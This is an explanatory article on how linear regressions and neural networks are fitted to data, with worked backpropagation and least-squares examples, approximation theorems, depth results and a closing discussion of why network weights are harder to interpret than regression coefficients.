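# How deep neural networks learn functions from data, and why those functions are hard to read

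## How regressions and neural networks are fitted to data

A deep neural network is a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the formula's outputs match a set of examples. These networks sort photographs, transcribe speech, translate between languages and produce the text of chatbots. They belong to machine learning, the field of building programs by fitting them to data instead of writing their rules by hand. Statisticians have fitted formulas to data for more than two centuries, and one of their oldest methods, linear regression, is still a common first choice for predicting one quantity from others. A network can capture relationships that a linear regression cannot, but people can seldom work out from the tuned numbers what relationship the network has captured.

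### Functions, examples and loss

Regression and neural networks are both ways of finding a function from data. A function is a rule that gives one output for each input. The input may be a single number, such as the floor area of a flat, or a long list, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The output may be a price, or a choice between "indoor" and "outdoor". *Regression* (2024), a chapter of MIT course notes, points out that real inputs seldom arrive as lists of numbers. Someone first has to turn a song or a person into measurements, such as the amount of bass in the song or the person's height. Machine-learning researchers call such a measurement a feature, and statisticians call it a predictor.

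A labelled example is an input paired with its correct output, called the label. Liang's *Machine Learning Basics* gives the example of photographs labelled indoor or outdoor. A model is a formula with blanks, and its parameters are the numbers that fill the blanks. Once training has fixed the parameters, the model applies one rule, the learned function, to every possible input, including inputs nobody has collected.

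Choosing among parameter values requires a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. For numerical outputs, the usual choice is squared loss, the square of the difference between the guess and the label. If the label is 3, guesses of 5 and 1 both have a loss of 4. Squared loss is well justified when the data scatter around a linear rule with bell-shaped noise, and it makes the algebra easy, but MIT treats it as one choice among several.

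The average loss over the examples used for fitting is the training error. A low training error does not show that a model will work on new examples. A program that stores every training example and returns zero for everything else has a training error of zero but is useless. Practitioners therefore hold back some labelled examples, called the test data, and compute the average loss on them after the parameters are final. This average is the test error. For classifiers, they more often report test accuracy, the share of test examples that the model gets right. The result carries over to new cases only under an assumption, usually that training and test examples come independently from the same probability distribution. For example, a low test error on flats in Madrid does not show that a model can predict the prices of flats in Oslo.

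### Linear regression and its one-step solution

Simple linear regression predicts the output from one predictor with a straight line, ŷ = θ₀ + θ₁x, where ŷ is the prediction. It has two parameters, the intercept θ₀ and the slope θ₁. Multiple linear regression adds up the contributions of several predictors, ŷ = θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d, so a model with d predictors has d + 1 parameters. With two predictors the formula describes a plane, and with more, the higher-dimensional equivalent.

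The method of least squares picks the parameters with the smallest average squared loss. Let X be a table with one row per training example and one column per predictor, plus a column of ones to take care of the intercept. Let y be the column of labels and θ the column of parameters. The average loss over n examples is then

(1/n)(Xθ − y)ᵀ(Xθ − y),

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. MIT finds the minimum as a calculus student would. The derivative of this expression with respect to θ is (2/n)Xᵀ(Xθ − y). At the minimum it equals zero, which gives XᵀXθ = Xᵀy, and multiplying both sides by the inverse of XᵀX gives

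θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

For three examples with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and labels 2, 2 and 5, XᵀX has the rows (3, 6) and (6, 14), Xᵀy is the column (9, 21), and the formula gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1.5. This line's predictions differ from the labels by 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and every other line has a larger sum of squared differences.

This calculation needs no search or starting guess, so two analysts with the same data get the same parameters, provided that XᵀX has an inverse. It has one exactly when no column of X is a linear combination of the others. This condition fails if, for example, an analyst enters floor area twice, in square metres and in square feet. One square metre is about 10.76 square feet, so raising the first coefficient by 10.76 and lowering the second by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. Infinitely many parameter settings then give the same smallest loss, and the formula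 cannot be used. Too few distinct examples have the same effect. In an MIT exercise, the data set is the point (1, 2) entered twice, so XᵀX has the rows (2, 4) and (4, 8) and no inverse.

Near-duplicates are more common than exact ones. The inverse then exists but contains very large numbers, so small changes in the data cause large changes in the coefficients. A standard remedy, ridge regression, adds a penalty to the loss equal to λ times the sum of the squared parameters. Its solution is (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This solution exists and is unique for any λ above zero.

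Slides by a University of Toronto statistician quote a machine-learning textbook that says the least-squares formula "constitutes a simple learning algorithm". Calling it learning is fair in one respect, because the parameters come only from the examples. The analyst still has to choose the predictors. A regression can fit a curve if the analyst adds x² as another column, and the calculation stays the same, but the method cannot add that column itself.

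### From a neuron to a deep network

A neural network builds its own columns. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a parameter (a weight), adds up the products, adds one more parameter (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

If φ leaves its argument unchanged, this is linear regression, according to computer-science notes from the University of Toronto. Neural networks often use ReLU (rectified linear unit) for φ, the function max(0, z). It leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so its graph is two straight pieces that meet at a kink.

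Several neurons that read the same inputs form a layer. If h is the list of outputs from the previous layer, the next layer computes φ(Wh + b), where W is a table with one row of weights per neuron and b is the list of biases (University of Edinburgh teaching notes). Each layer feeds its outputs to the next, so the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes the whole network as f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))) and defines its depth as n, the number of functions in the chain. The last layer gives the prediction, and the layers before it are called hidden layers. Engineers choose the nonlinear function φ, the number of layers and the number of neurons in each (Shen 2026, *Intro to Machine Learning*), and training sets the weights and biases.

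The nonlinear function looks like a minor detail, yet without it depth would add nothing. Let one layer compute 3x + 1 and let the next double its input and add 5. The pair computes 2(3x + 1) + 5, which is 6x + 7, a single straight line. In general

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again one table of weights and one list of biases. *Visual Backpropagation* (2019) carries the same algebra through three layers and arrives at an ordinary linear regression. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports a numerical check, in which random data passed through two linear layers matched the single combined layer to within 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. However many purely linear layers an engineer stacks, the result computes nothing that a linear regression could not.

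One kink per neuron is enough to keep the layers from collapsing into a single linear function. For example, two ReLU neurons can compute max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which equals the distance of x from zero. Its graph is a V, which no straight line can match. Networks with more neurons can form more complicated shapes, and mathematicians have proved that a network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. This result is known as universal approximation.

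### Gradient descent and backpropagation, with one step by hand

The kinks also rule out the one-step solution. In a network, parameters of one layer multiply the outputs of another, and setting the derivatives to zero gives equations that nobody can solve in general with a formula, so a computer has to search for good parameter values. The crudest search, which MIT presents half in jest for regression, draws values at random many times and keeps the best set. This works tolerably with two parameters but is hopeless with thousands, because almost every random setting is bad.

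Gradient descent lowers the loss by making many small changes to the parameters. At each step, the computer calculates the derivative of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly while the others stayed fixed. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss: new value = old value − step size × derivative.

A network with a single hidden neuron is enough to show the whole procedure. The model is v·max(0, wx + b), and its parameters start at w = 0.5, b = 0 and v = 1. The only training example is x = 2 with the label 3. The loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1.

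The forward pass computes the output. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0 = 1, ReLU passes it unchanged, and multiplying by v gives an output of 1. The loss is ½(1 − 3)² = 2.

The backward pass computes the derivatives of the loss, starting at the output. The derivative for the output is the output minus the label, 1 − 3 = −2, so a slightly larger output would lower the loss. The output is v times the neuron's value, and both are 1. The derivative for v is therefore −2 times the neuron's value, or −2 × 1 = −2, and the derivative for the neuron's value is −2 times v, which is also −2. ReLU has slope 1 for positive sums, so the derivative for the weighted sum is still −2. The bias is added directly to that sum, so its derivative is also −2. The weight is multiplied by x, which is 2, so its derivative is −2 × 2 = −4.

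| Parameter | Before | Derivative of the loss | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | −2 | 1.2 |
| w | 0.5 | −4 | 0.9 |
| b | 0 | −2 | 0.2 |

With the new values the weighted sum is 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2, and the output is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The loss has fallen from 2 to ½(2.4 − 3)² = 0.18. A second step overshoots slightly, giving an output of about 3.12 and a loss of about 0.007.

The starting point matters in a way it doesn't in least squares. If w had started at −0.5, the weighted sum would have been −1 and ReLU would have returned 0. All three derivatives would then have been 0, so gradient descent would not have changed the parameters, and the output would have stayed at 0 even though the label is 3.

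Working backwards from the output in this way is called backpropagation. It applies the chain rule of calculus, reusing each layer's derivatives to compute those of the layer before it. One backward pass computes all the derivatives with a few times the work of one forward pass. Estimating them by nudging one parameter at a time and rerunning the network would take a million reruns per step for a network with a million parameters.

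Seppo Linnainmaa published the modern form of backpropagation in his 1970 master's thesis. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), published in *Nature*, made it popular among neural network researchers. One of the paper's tasks was to detect whether a row of six on-or-off inputs is symmetrical about its middle. No weighted sum of the inputs can do this, because a single input gives no evidence about whether the row is symmetrical. A network with two hidden neurons, which used a nonlinear function other than ReLU, solved the task after 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns.

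The initial weights in that experiment were random numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. Randomness is necessary because two hidden neurons that start with identical weights also get identical derivatives, and so remain copies of each other. It also means that two runs on the same data can end with different parameters. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that the method might stop at a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. In their experience, this rarely did much harm and happened only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. They suggested that extra connections open paths around the barriers between a local minimum and better settings. They based this on small problems and did not prove it. Local minima are not a problem for least squares regression.

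### Image classifiers and language models

An image classifier differs from the one-neuron model mainly in its output. The input is the pixel values, and the final layer produces one score per category. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an online textbook, uses the example of low-resolution pictures of clothing in ten categories. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. If the only categories were coat, shirt and bag, scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

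The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct category. The loss is about 0.41 if the picture shows a coat and about 2.41 if it shows a bag. The derivative of the loss with respect to each category's score is that category's probability, minus 1 if the category is correct, which has the same form as "output minus label" in the worked example. The backward pass then runs through the layers as before. In practice, the computer averages the derivatives over a batch of pictures before each step, because going through the whole collection for every step would be slow.

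Developers fit language models, the networks behind chatbots, by the same procedure. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input is a stretch of text, the label is the token that comes next, and the final layer produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. For the input "Water boils at a hundred", the label might be "degrees". Any document supplies a label at almost every position, so nobody has to write the labels and the training sets can be very large. Developers usually then train the model further, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. This changes what the loss measures, but training still uses derivatives to adjust the parameters.

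Language models are trained at a much larger scale than the hand calculation. *LightMTP* (2026), a study of model variants that also predict tokens further ahead, used 524,288 tokens for each update of its small experimental models. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese model with 8.59 billion parameters, trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens in 3.5 million updates, an average of about three million tokens per update. Each update repeats the operation in the table above for every parameter.

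### How many parameters

The Iris data set, often used to teach statistics, has four measurements for each of 150 flowers. A linear regression on all four measurements has five parameters, counting the intercept, and they fit on one line of a page. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. It has 2.8 trillion of them, 560 billion times as many as the regression, according to Mo and Wu (2026), in *Moonshot AI releases world's largest open-weight model by parameter count*. Reading them all at one per second, without stopping, would take nearly 89,000 years.

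Kimi K3 uses only some of its total parameters for each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many parallel sub-networks ("experts") and a small routing component that picks a few of them for each token. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the amount of computation grows with the parameters in use, while the capacity to store information grows with the total. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time and about 104 billion parameters per token. The developer's report on another Chinese model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 1.6 trillion parameters in total for the larger version and 49 billion in use per token, spread over 61 layers. Processing a single token therefore still involves tens of billions of parameters, and the next token may use a different selection.

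### What training checks

During training, the forward pass produces an output, the loss compares it with the label, and the backward pass converts the difference into changes to the parameters. Testing makes the same comparison on new examples. Neither training nor testing produces or scores a statement of the rule that the model has come to follow.

In the one-neuron model, different settings can fit the same data equally well. The settings w = 1.5, b = 0, v = 1 give an output of 3 for the input 2, and so do the settings w = 0, b = 3, v = 1, so the loss is zero in both cases. But the first function rises with its input and the second is flat, so for an input of 4 they return 6 and 3. Another labelled example at 4 would distinguish them. If the data contain no example on which two functions differ, the loss gives no reason to prefer either, and neither does a test set that also lacks such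 examples.

The data provide even less of a check on the hidden neurons, which Rumelhart and colleagues defined as units whose desired states are "not specified by the task". They trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to name the relative. It trained on 100 of the 104 such facts and got the other four right, which is encouraging but a very small test. Nothing in the training data mentioned nationality or generation. To make the weights easier to interpret, the researchers shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each change. They then drew the weights as black and white rectangles to see what the hidden neurons had come to represent. One neuron mostly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked the generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family.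 This interpretation was separate from the training, and people did it by eye on a network whose layer sizes imply 576 connection weights.

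## What networks can represent in theory

Training picks one function from the set that a network's parameters can produce. Since the 1980s, mathematicians have studied how broad that set is. Their best-known result, universal approximation, is weaker than its name suggests, and polynomial regression has the same property.

### The universal approximation theorem

Take a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of N neurons, whose output is

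g(x) = v₁φ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_Nφ(w_N·x + b_N),

where w·x stands for the weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose that φ is continuous and is not a polynomial. Let f be any continuous function (one whose graph has no jumps) on the box where every input lies between 0 and 1, and let ε be any tolerance above zero. Then there are a number N and a setting of the parameters for which g(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε everywhere in the box.

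Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved this for every continuous φ that approaches 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended it to bounded, nonconstant φ in general. ReLU is unbounded, so neither result covers it directly. But max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) is 0 up to z = 0, rises to 1 at z = 1, and stays there, so it meets Cybenko's condition. Two ReLUs can therefore replace one of his neurons. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that the exact condition is that φ is not a polynomial. If φ(z) = z², for example, every neuron computes a quadratic, and a sum of quadratics is still a quadratic, however many neurons there are.

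The bounded range also matters because a ReLU network with one input has finitely many kinks. Beyond the last kink its graph is a straight line, which cannot keep following x² or a sine wave. Continuity is a restriction for classifiers because the correct answer jumps at the border between two categories. Cybenko showed that a network can still make the volume of misclassified inputs arbitrarily small, though without a guarantee about where they lie.

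### A proof for one input

With one input and ReLU neurons, the proof is short and gives the number of neurons. Take a function f on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope is never steeper than L, so that f(x) and f(y) differ by at most L times the distance between x and y. Cut the interval into N pieces of width h = 1/N, at the points t₁ = h, t₂ = 2h and so on. On each piece, join the values of f at the two ends with a straight line. Let g be the resulting function and s₁, …, s_N the slopes of its lines.

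One layer of ReLUs computes g exactly:

g(x) = f(0) + s₁max(0, x) + (s₂ − s₁)max(0, x − t₁) + … + (s_N − s_{N−1})max(0, x − t_{N−1}).

On the first piece, only the first neuron is above zero, and the slope is s₁. Past t₁, the second neuron adds s₂ − s₁ to the slope, making it s₂, and each later neuron adjusts the slope in the same way. The formula uses N neurons, one per piece, and f(0) is the output bias.

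To bound the error, take a point x at distance a from the left end of its piece and b from the right end, so a + b = h. The height of the line at x is b/h times the left mark plus a/h times the right mark. Since f(x) is within La of the left mark and within Lb of the right one, the error is at most

(b/h)La + (a/h)Lb = 2Lab/h.

The product ab is largest in the middle of the piece, where a and b are both h/2, and there the bound equals Lh/2. For a function with slope at most 3 and a tolerance of 0.01, pieces of width 1/150 are narrow enough, so 150 neurons suffice. The actual error is often smaller than the bound. For example, the two-piece approximation of x² is 0.5max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5). Its largest error is 0.0625, while the bound is 0.5.

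The construction also works for continuous functions with no limit on their steepness, such as the square root, which is infinitely steep at zero. This works because a continuous function on a closed range changes by less than ε across any sufficiently narrow piece, and the line stays between the two marks.

### What the theorem leaves open

This construction uses the value of f at every cut point, but in practice we have only a finite list of examples, at whatever inputs the data contain. Cybenko's proof for many inputs gives no construction. He assumes that networks cannot approximate some continuous function and derives a contradiction. These proofs show that good parameters exist, but not that gradient descent will find them or that the data are enough to distinguish them from other parameters that fit equally well.

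The other gap is the number of neurons, since the theorem allows any number of them and weights of any size. If 150 steps are enough for one input, a grid with 150 steps per input has 22,500 cells for two inputs and about 6 × 10²¹ for ten. A cleverer construction may need far fewer neurons for a particular function, but no construction can do this for functions in general. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) give a counting argument for this in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*. If a function has n on-or-off inputs, they can be set in 2ⁿ ways. A yes-or-no function assigns an answer to each of these, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions, and singling one out takes 2ⁿ bits, which a network has to hold in its parameters. Once n passes 260, a typical function needs more bits than there are atoms in the universe, and a photograph with a million pixels has far more inputs than that.

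### Regression is universal too

Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded range, by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A multiple regression can therefore fit any continuous relationship on that range if an analyst adds enough columns for x₁², x₁x₂, x₁³ and so on, so universality does not set networks apart.

A polynomial in many predictors can have a very large number of terms. With n predictors, there are (n + D)!/(n!D!) terms up to degree D. The four measurements of the Iris flowers give 35 terms up to degree three. A hundred predictors give 176,851 terms up to degree three and about 97 million up to degree five. For a million pixels, there are about 500 billion quadratic terms alone.

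The more useful difference is that training adjusts the hidden neurons as well as the weights on their outputs. If an engineer froze the weights and biases inside the hidden neurons, the network's output would be a linear regression on N columns, one for each neuron, and least squares would fit it. Suppose a function of one input is flat from 0 to 0.9 and wiggles between 0.9 and 1. A regression on evenly spaced kinks puts nine-tenths of its terms on the flat part, whereas a network can move nearly all its kinks to the last tenth.

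*Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) examines how much this gains with many inputs. Barron considered functions that do not oscillate too much. Such a function can be written as a sum of waves, and his measure of oscillation, C, adds up the heights of the waves, each multiplied by its frequency. On a ball of radius r, one hidden layer of n neurons can bring the average squared error down to (2rC)²/n or less. Barron also proved that for a regression on any n terms picked in advance, some function in the same class leaves a squared error of at least the order of (1/n)^(2/d), where d is the number of inputs.

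Halving his bound for the network takes twice as many neurons, however many inputs d there are. Halving the error of order (1/n)^(2/d) takes 2^(d/2) times as many terms, which is 32 times as many for ten inputs, 1,024 times for twenty and about 10¹⁵ times for a hundred. The learned terms have the better rate when there are three or more inputs.

Barron's proof for networks uses random sampling. Each function in his class is an average over infinitely many possible neurons. The average of n neurons drawn at random approximates the function with an expected squared error that shrinks like 1/n. At least one draw must do as well as this expectation, so some network of n neurons achieves that error. Approximations that use a fixed list of terms do worse because the number of different waves with the same frequency grows exponentially with the input dimension d. A list chosen in advance omits most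 of these waves, so it poorly approximates functions made of the omitted ones.

The comparison has several caveats. Barron warned that C is often exponentially large in d, in which case the network needs exponentially many neurons. But he also listed many functions for which C grows only in proportion to d or its square root. He showed that choosing the neurons one at a time can preserve the 1/n rate, but he knew of no algorithm proven to find good ones in reasonable time. The limit on fixed terms applies to the worst function in a class, so fixed terms can still work well for a particular function. For example, an analyst who knows that braking distance rises with the square of speed can use speed squared as a fixed term and doesn't need a network.

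### What depth adds

A single hidden layer is enough for universal approximation, so extra layers cannot widen the set of functions within reach. They can make some functions much cheaper. The clearest example comes from Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*. It starts from a tent-shaped function on the range from 0 to 1, which rises from 0 to 1 over the first half and falls back to 0 over the second. Two ReLUs compute it:

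T(x) = 2max(0, x) − 4max(0, x − ½).

A second copy of T can take the output of the first as its input. As x goes from 0 to ½, the first copy's output rises from 0 to 1, so the second copy traces a whole tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, the first copy's output falls from 1 to 0, and the second copy traces the tent again in reverse. The combined graph has two tents, made of four straight pieces. Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces. Mathematicians call such a piece a linear region, a part of the input space on which a ReLU network computes one linear formula.

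In a network with one input and a single hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one kink to the function the network computes. With m neurons, the function therefore has at most m + 1 pieces. A sawtooth with 1,024 pieces needs at least 1,023 neurons in a single hidden layer, but only twenty in total when they are stacked in ten layers.

| Layers of two ReLUs | ReLUs in total | Linear pieces | Neurons needed in one hidden layer |
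|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | at least 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | at least 31 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | at least 1,023 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | at least 1,048,575 |

Stacking layers multiplies the number of pieces, whereas adding neurons side by side only adds to it. Telgarsky showed that a shallow network can need far more neurons even to approximate the sawtooth. He used a classification task with 2ᵏ evenly spaced points whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. A network of 2k layers with two neurons each labels every point correctly. (He counts two layers per tent because he passes each tent through one more ReLU, which leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged.) For k = 43, that network has 172 neurons, while any network with two layers of 524,288 neurons each mislabels at least one-sixth of the points.

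Researchers have since found other kinds of separations. The survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2016 result by Eldan and Shamir, who showed that two hidden layers of moderate size can express some functions of many inputs that one hidden layer cannot even approximate without a number of neurons exponential in the number of inputs. Multiplication is a more familiar example. Because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv, and because any smooth curve looks like a parabola close up, four neurons with a smooth φ can multiply two small numbers to any desired accuracy. Deep networks can multiply many numbers by multiplying them in pairs. According to Lin and colleagues, multiplying n numbers in a single hidden layer takes at least 2ⁿ neurons, or about a million for n = 20.

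How much of this carries over to practice is less clear. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that Telgarsky's theorem concerns particular functions. The theorem doesn't show that practical tasks resemble them, or that training would find the compact deep network if they did. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network by the size of its weights instead of the number of its neurons, and by that measure the sawtooth's advantage disappears. The ten-layer sawtooth has few neurons, but each layer doubles the slope, so the final slope is 1,024. The paper's measure compounds this stretching from layer to layer, so the sawtooth's measured size grows exponentially at every depth. Telgarsky had already remarked in 2015 that an analysis based on the steepest slope could erase the benefit he had proved. Depth saves neurons on functions that fold their input many times, but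 these functions are also extremely sensitive to small changes in the input.

### Fitting any finite set of labels

Fitting a finite training set is much easier than approximating a function everywhere. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n distinct points with d inputs each.

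The proof constructs the network directly. It uses d weights to turn each point into a single number, chosen so that no two points get the same number. The points are then sorted by that number, and each of the n neurons gets a threshold. The first threshold is just below the smallest number, and each of the others is between two neighbouring numbers. At the lowest point only the first neuron is above zero, so its output weight alone must produce the first label, and dividing the label by the neuron's value gives that weight. At the second point two neurons are above zero, but only the second output weight is still unknown. Continuing up the list gives all n output weights. Together with the n thresholds and the d initial weights, they make 2n + d numbers.

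The earlier regression example had inputs 1, 2 and 3 with labels 2, 2 and 5. With thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the recipe gives output weights of 4, −8 and 14:

g(x) = 4max(0, x − 0.5) − 8max(0, x − 1.5) + 14max(0, x − 2.5).

Unlike the least-squares line, this function passes through all three points. At x = 2.5 it returns 0, although the labels on either side are 2 and 5; the line gives 3.75. At x = 4 it returns 15, where the line gives 6. The three examples don't rule out the network's answers, but few people would choose them.

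CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images. Zhang and colleagues cropped them to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 2,352 inputs per image. By their formula, 102,352 weights are enough to reproduce any labelling of these images, including a meaningless one. The networks they trained had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters and did fit random labels, which confirms that training can make use of this capacity. Regression can also fit any labelling if it has at least as many predictors as examples and no example's row is a combination of the others.

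Networks with this capacity often do well on test data. Theorems about what a network can represent cannot explain why, because the same network could also represent a function that fails on every new example.

### The argument from structured tasks

Lin and colleagues propose that neural networks succeed partly because of how the physical world is structured. Almost all possible functions are indistinguishable from random ones, and no network of feasible size could learn them. The functions people want to learn come from physical processes, which are far more orderly.

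They name three kinds of order. Physical laws tend to involve polynomials of low degree, typically two to four. Things directly affect only what is near them. The same laws hold at every place and time. Their example is a row of n air-pressure readings from a microphone. If the logarithm of a row's probability is a quadratic polynomial, the formula has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, or 501,501 for a thousand readings. If only neighbouring readings interact, about 2,000 coefficients remain. If the interaction is also the same at every moment, three are enough.

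The argument also gives a reason to use deep networks. In a simplified account of how a picture arises, the choice between cat and dog determines the animal's colouring, shape and posture. These features determine a flat image, and further steps shift the image and add a background. Each step needs only a modest number of parameters. A classifier has to work back from the pixels to the animal, and Lin and colleagues show that it can undo the steps one at a time without losing any information the picture contains about the animal. A deep network with at least one layer per step suits this task well. They call the cat-and-dog example deliberately contrived. They also concede that the simplicity can disappear if an observer sees only some of the variables or sees them in scrambled form, and pixels are arguably a scrambled view of the variables that describe an animal.

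The philosophers of science Batterman and Woodward (2025) criticise that gap in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. They agree that the structure of the world matters but doubt that networks compute simple functions. They argue that the low-degree polynomials of physics may have little to do with recognising dogs. They think image classifiers pick up correlations among many pixels at once, and formulas for such correlations are likely to be complicated. They cite work on the statistics of images as support. Collections of very different pictures share a regular pattern of correlations that random data lack, and the weights of networks trained on pictures depart from the statistics of random numbers in a characteristic way. This indirect evidence makes it plausible that networks absorb complicated structure from the data, but it does not identify the function that any one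 network computes.

Both positions allow that a function can belong to a tiny, structured minority and still be very long to write down, which matters for readability. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^32,000,000 different functions. Thirty on-or-off inputs already allow 2^1,073,741,824 yes-or-no functions, so the network can compute only a tiny fraction of them. Yet specifying one of the network's functions by its parameters takes 32 million bits, about as much as 2,000 pages of plain text. A shorter description may exist for the functions that training produces. Batterman and Woodward suspect that the relevant correlations may not translate into categories that people recognise, and they regard this as an empirical question.

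## What can be read from a regression and from a network

The parameters of a linear regression already describe the learned function briefly. Suppose a regression on past sales of flats gives

price = 40,000 + 3,000 × area − 500 × age,

with the price in euros, the area in square metres and the age in years. The coefficient 3,000 is the difference in predicted price between two flats of the same age when one is a square metre larger. The difference is the same for small flats and large ones, old and new. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, names this among the reasons why linear models are readable, and no other kind of model has the property. Anyone who knows how the formula behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere.

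Holding the other inputs fixed can make a coefficient surprising. Larger flats have more rooms, and flats with more rooms cost more. But if a regression includes both area and the number of rooms, the coefficient for rooms may well be negative, because it compares flats of equal area, where an extra room means smaller rooms.

### Standard errors and causes

Another sample of sales would give slightly different coefficients, and the standard error estimates how much a coefficient varies from sample to sample. In a fairly large sample, the coefficient plus or minus two standard errors is roughly a 95 per cent confidence interval. A coefficient of 3,000 euros per square metre with a standard error of 200 therefore has an interval from 2,600 to 3,400. The usual calculation of the standard error assumes that the formula has the right form and that the examples are independent.

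A small standard error doesn't show that enlarging a particular flat by a square metre would raise its price by 3,000 euros, because that is a causal claim. Large flats may be common in pleasant neighbourhoods, which raise prices by themselves. A coefficient can be read causally only if the regression includes everything that affects both the input and the outcome, the outcome doesn't influence the input, and none of the inputs held fixed is a consequence of the one under study. A randomised experiment rules out common causes, but sales records don't come from one. Lipton (2018) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the associations found by machine learning in general may also have an unobserved cause. Such an association, like the one between smoking and lung cancer, can still suggest a hypothesis for scientists to test.

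### Four points and three exact fits

A staircase light has a switch on each of two floors and is on when exactly one switch is up. Let x₁ and x₂ be the switches and y the light. The data are four points: y is 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Multiple regression gives an intercept of 0.5 and two slopes of zero. The labels average 0.5 whether x₁ is 0 or 1, so its slope is zero, and the same holds for x₂. Every prediction is 0.5 and therefore off by 0.5, even though flipping either switch always changes the light.

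More data would only make the estimates of zero more precise, even though each input affects the output in every case. With 100 observations of each combination, the standard error of each slope is about 0.05, and the confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.1.

If the analyst adds the product x₁x₂ as a third column, least squares finds an exact fit:

ŷ = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂.

The coefficient of x₁ is now 1, but this is its effect only when x₂ is 0. The general effect can still be read from the formula with one more step. Raising x₁ by one unit changes the prediction by 1 − 2x₂, which is +1 when the other switch is down and −1 when it is up.

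Two small ReLU networks also fit the four points exactly. Network A is

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and network B is

max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Network A computes the distance between the two inputs. Network B computes their sum when that sum is at most 1. For larger sums, its output falls, reaching 0 when the sum is 2. The networks can give different outputs when inputs fall between 0 and 1, as they could with dimmers in place of switches.

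| Model | Prediction at (0.5, 0.5) | Prediction at (0.2, 0.6) | Slope for x₁ at (0.2, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression without the product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Regression with the product | 0.5 | 0.56 | −0.2 |
| Network A | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |
| Network B | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

The last three models have zero loss, yet they differ even in whether a small increase in x₁ raises or lowers the prediction.

Classifiers can hide further differences, because they turn a score into a category by comparing it with a cutoff. *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* (Kumar, 2026) studies a rule that assigns 1 inside a box and 0 outside. Kumar constructs a smooth score that is at least 1 exactly inside the box. With a cutoff of 1, this score gives the right category everywhere, even though the rule jumps from 0 to 1 at the border and the score changes smoothly. A classifier can therefore be almost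 perfectly accurate even when its score is very different from the rule.

### Why weights resist reading

Statisticians call parameters identifiable if the evidence determines them uniquely. A least-squares regression usually has one best set of coefficients. A network's weights are not identifiable, even from the learned function's output at every possible input, because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

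Exchanging the two neurons of network A, together with their output weights, changes nothing. A layer of 100 neurons allows about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ such orderings. Rescaling changes nothing either. For any positive c, max(0, cz) equals c times max(0, z), so one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its output weight by c. The first neuron of network A could just as well be

0.01max(0, 100x₁ − 100x₂).

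A large weight therefore does not mean that the input is important. A regression coefficient also depends on the unit of measurement, but the analyst chose that unit and can look it up, whereas nobody chose a unit for a hidden neuron.

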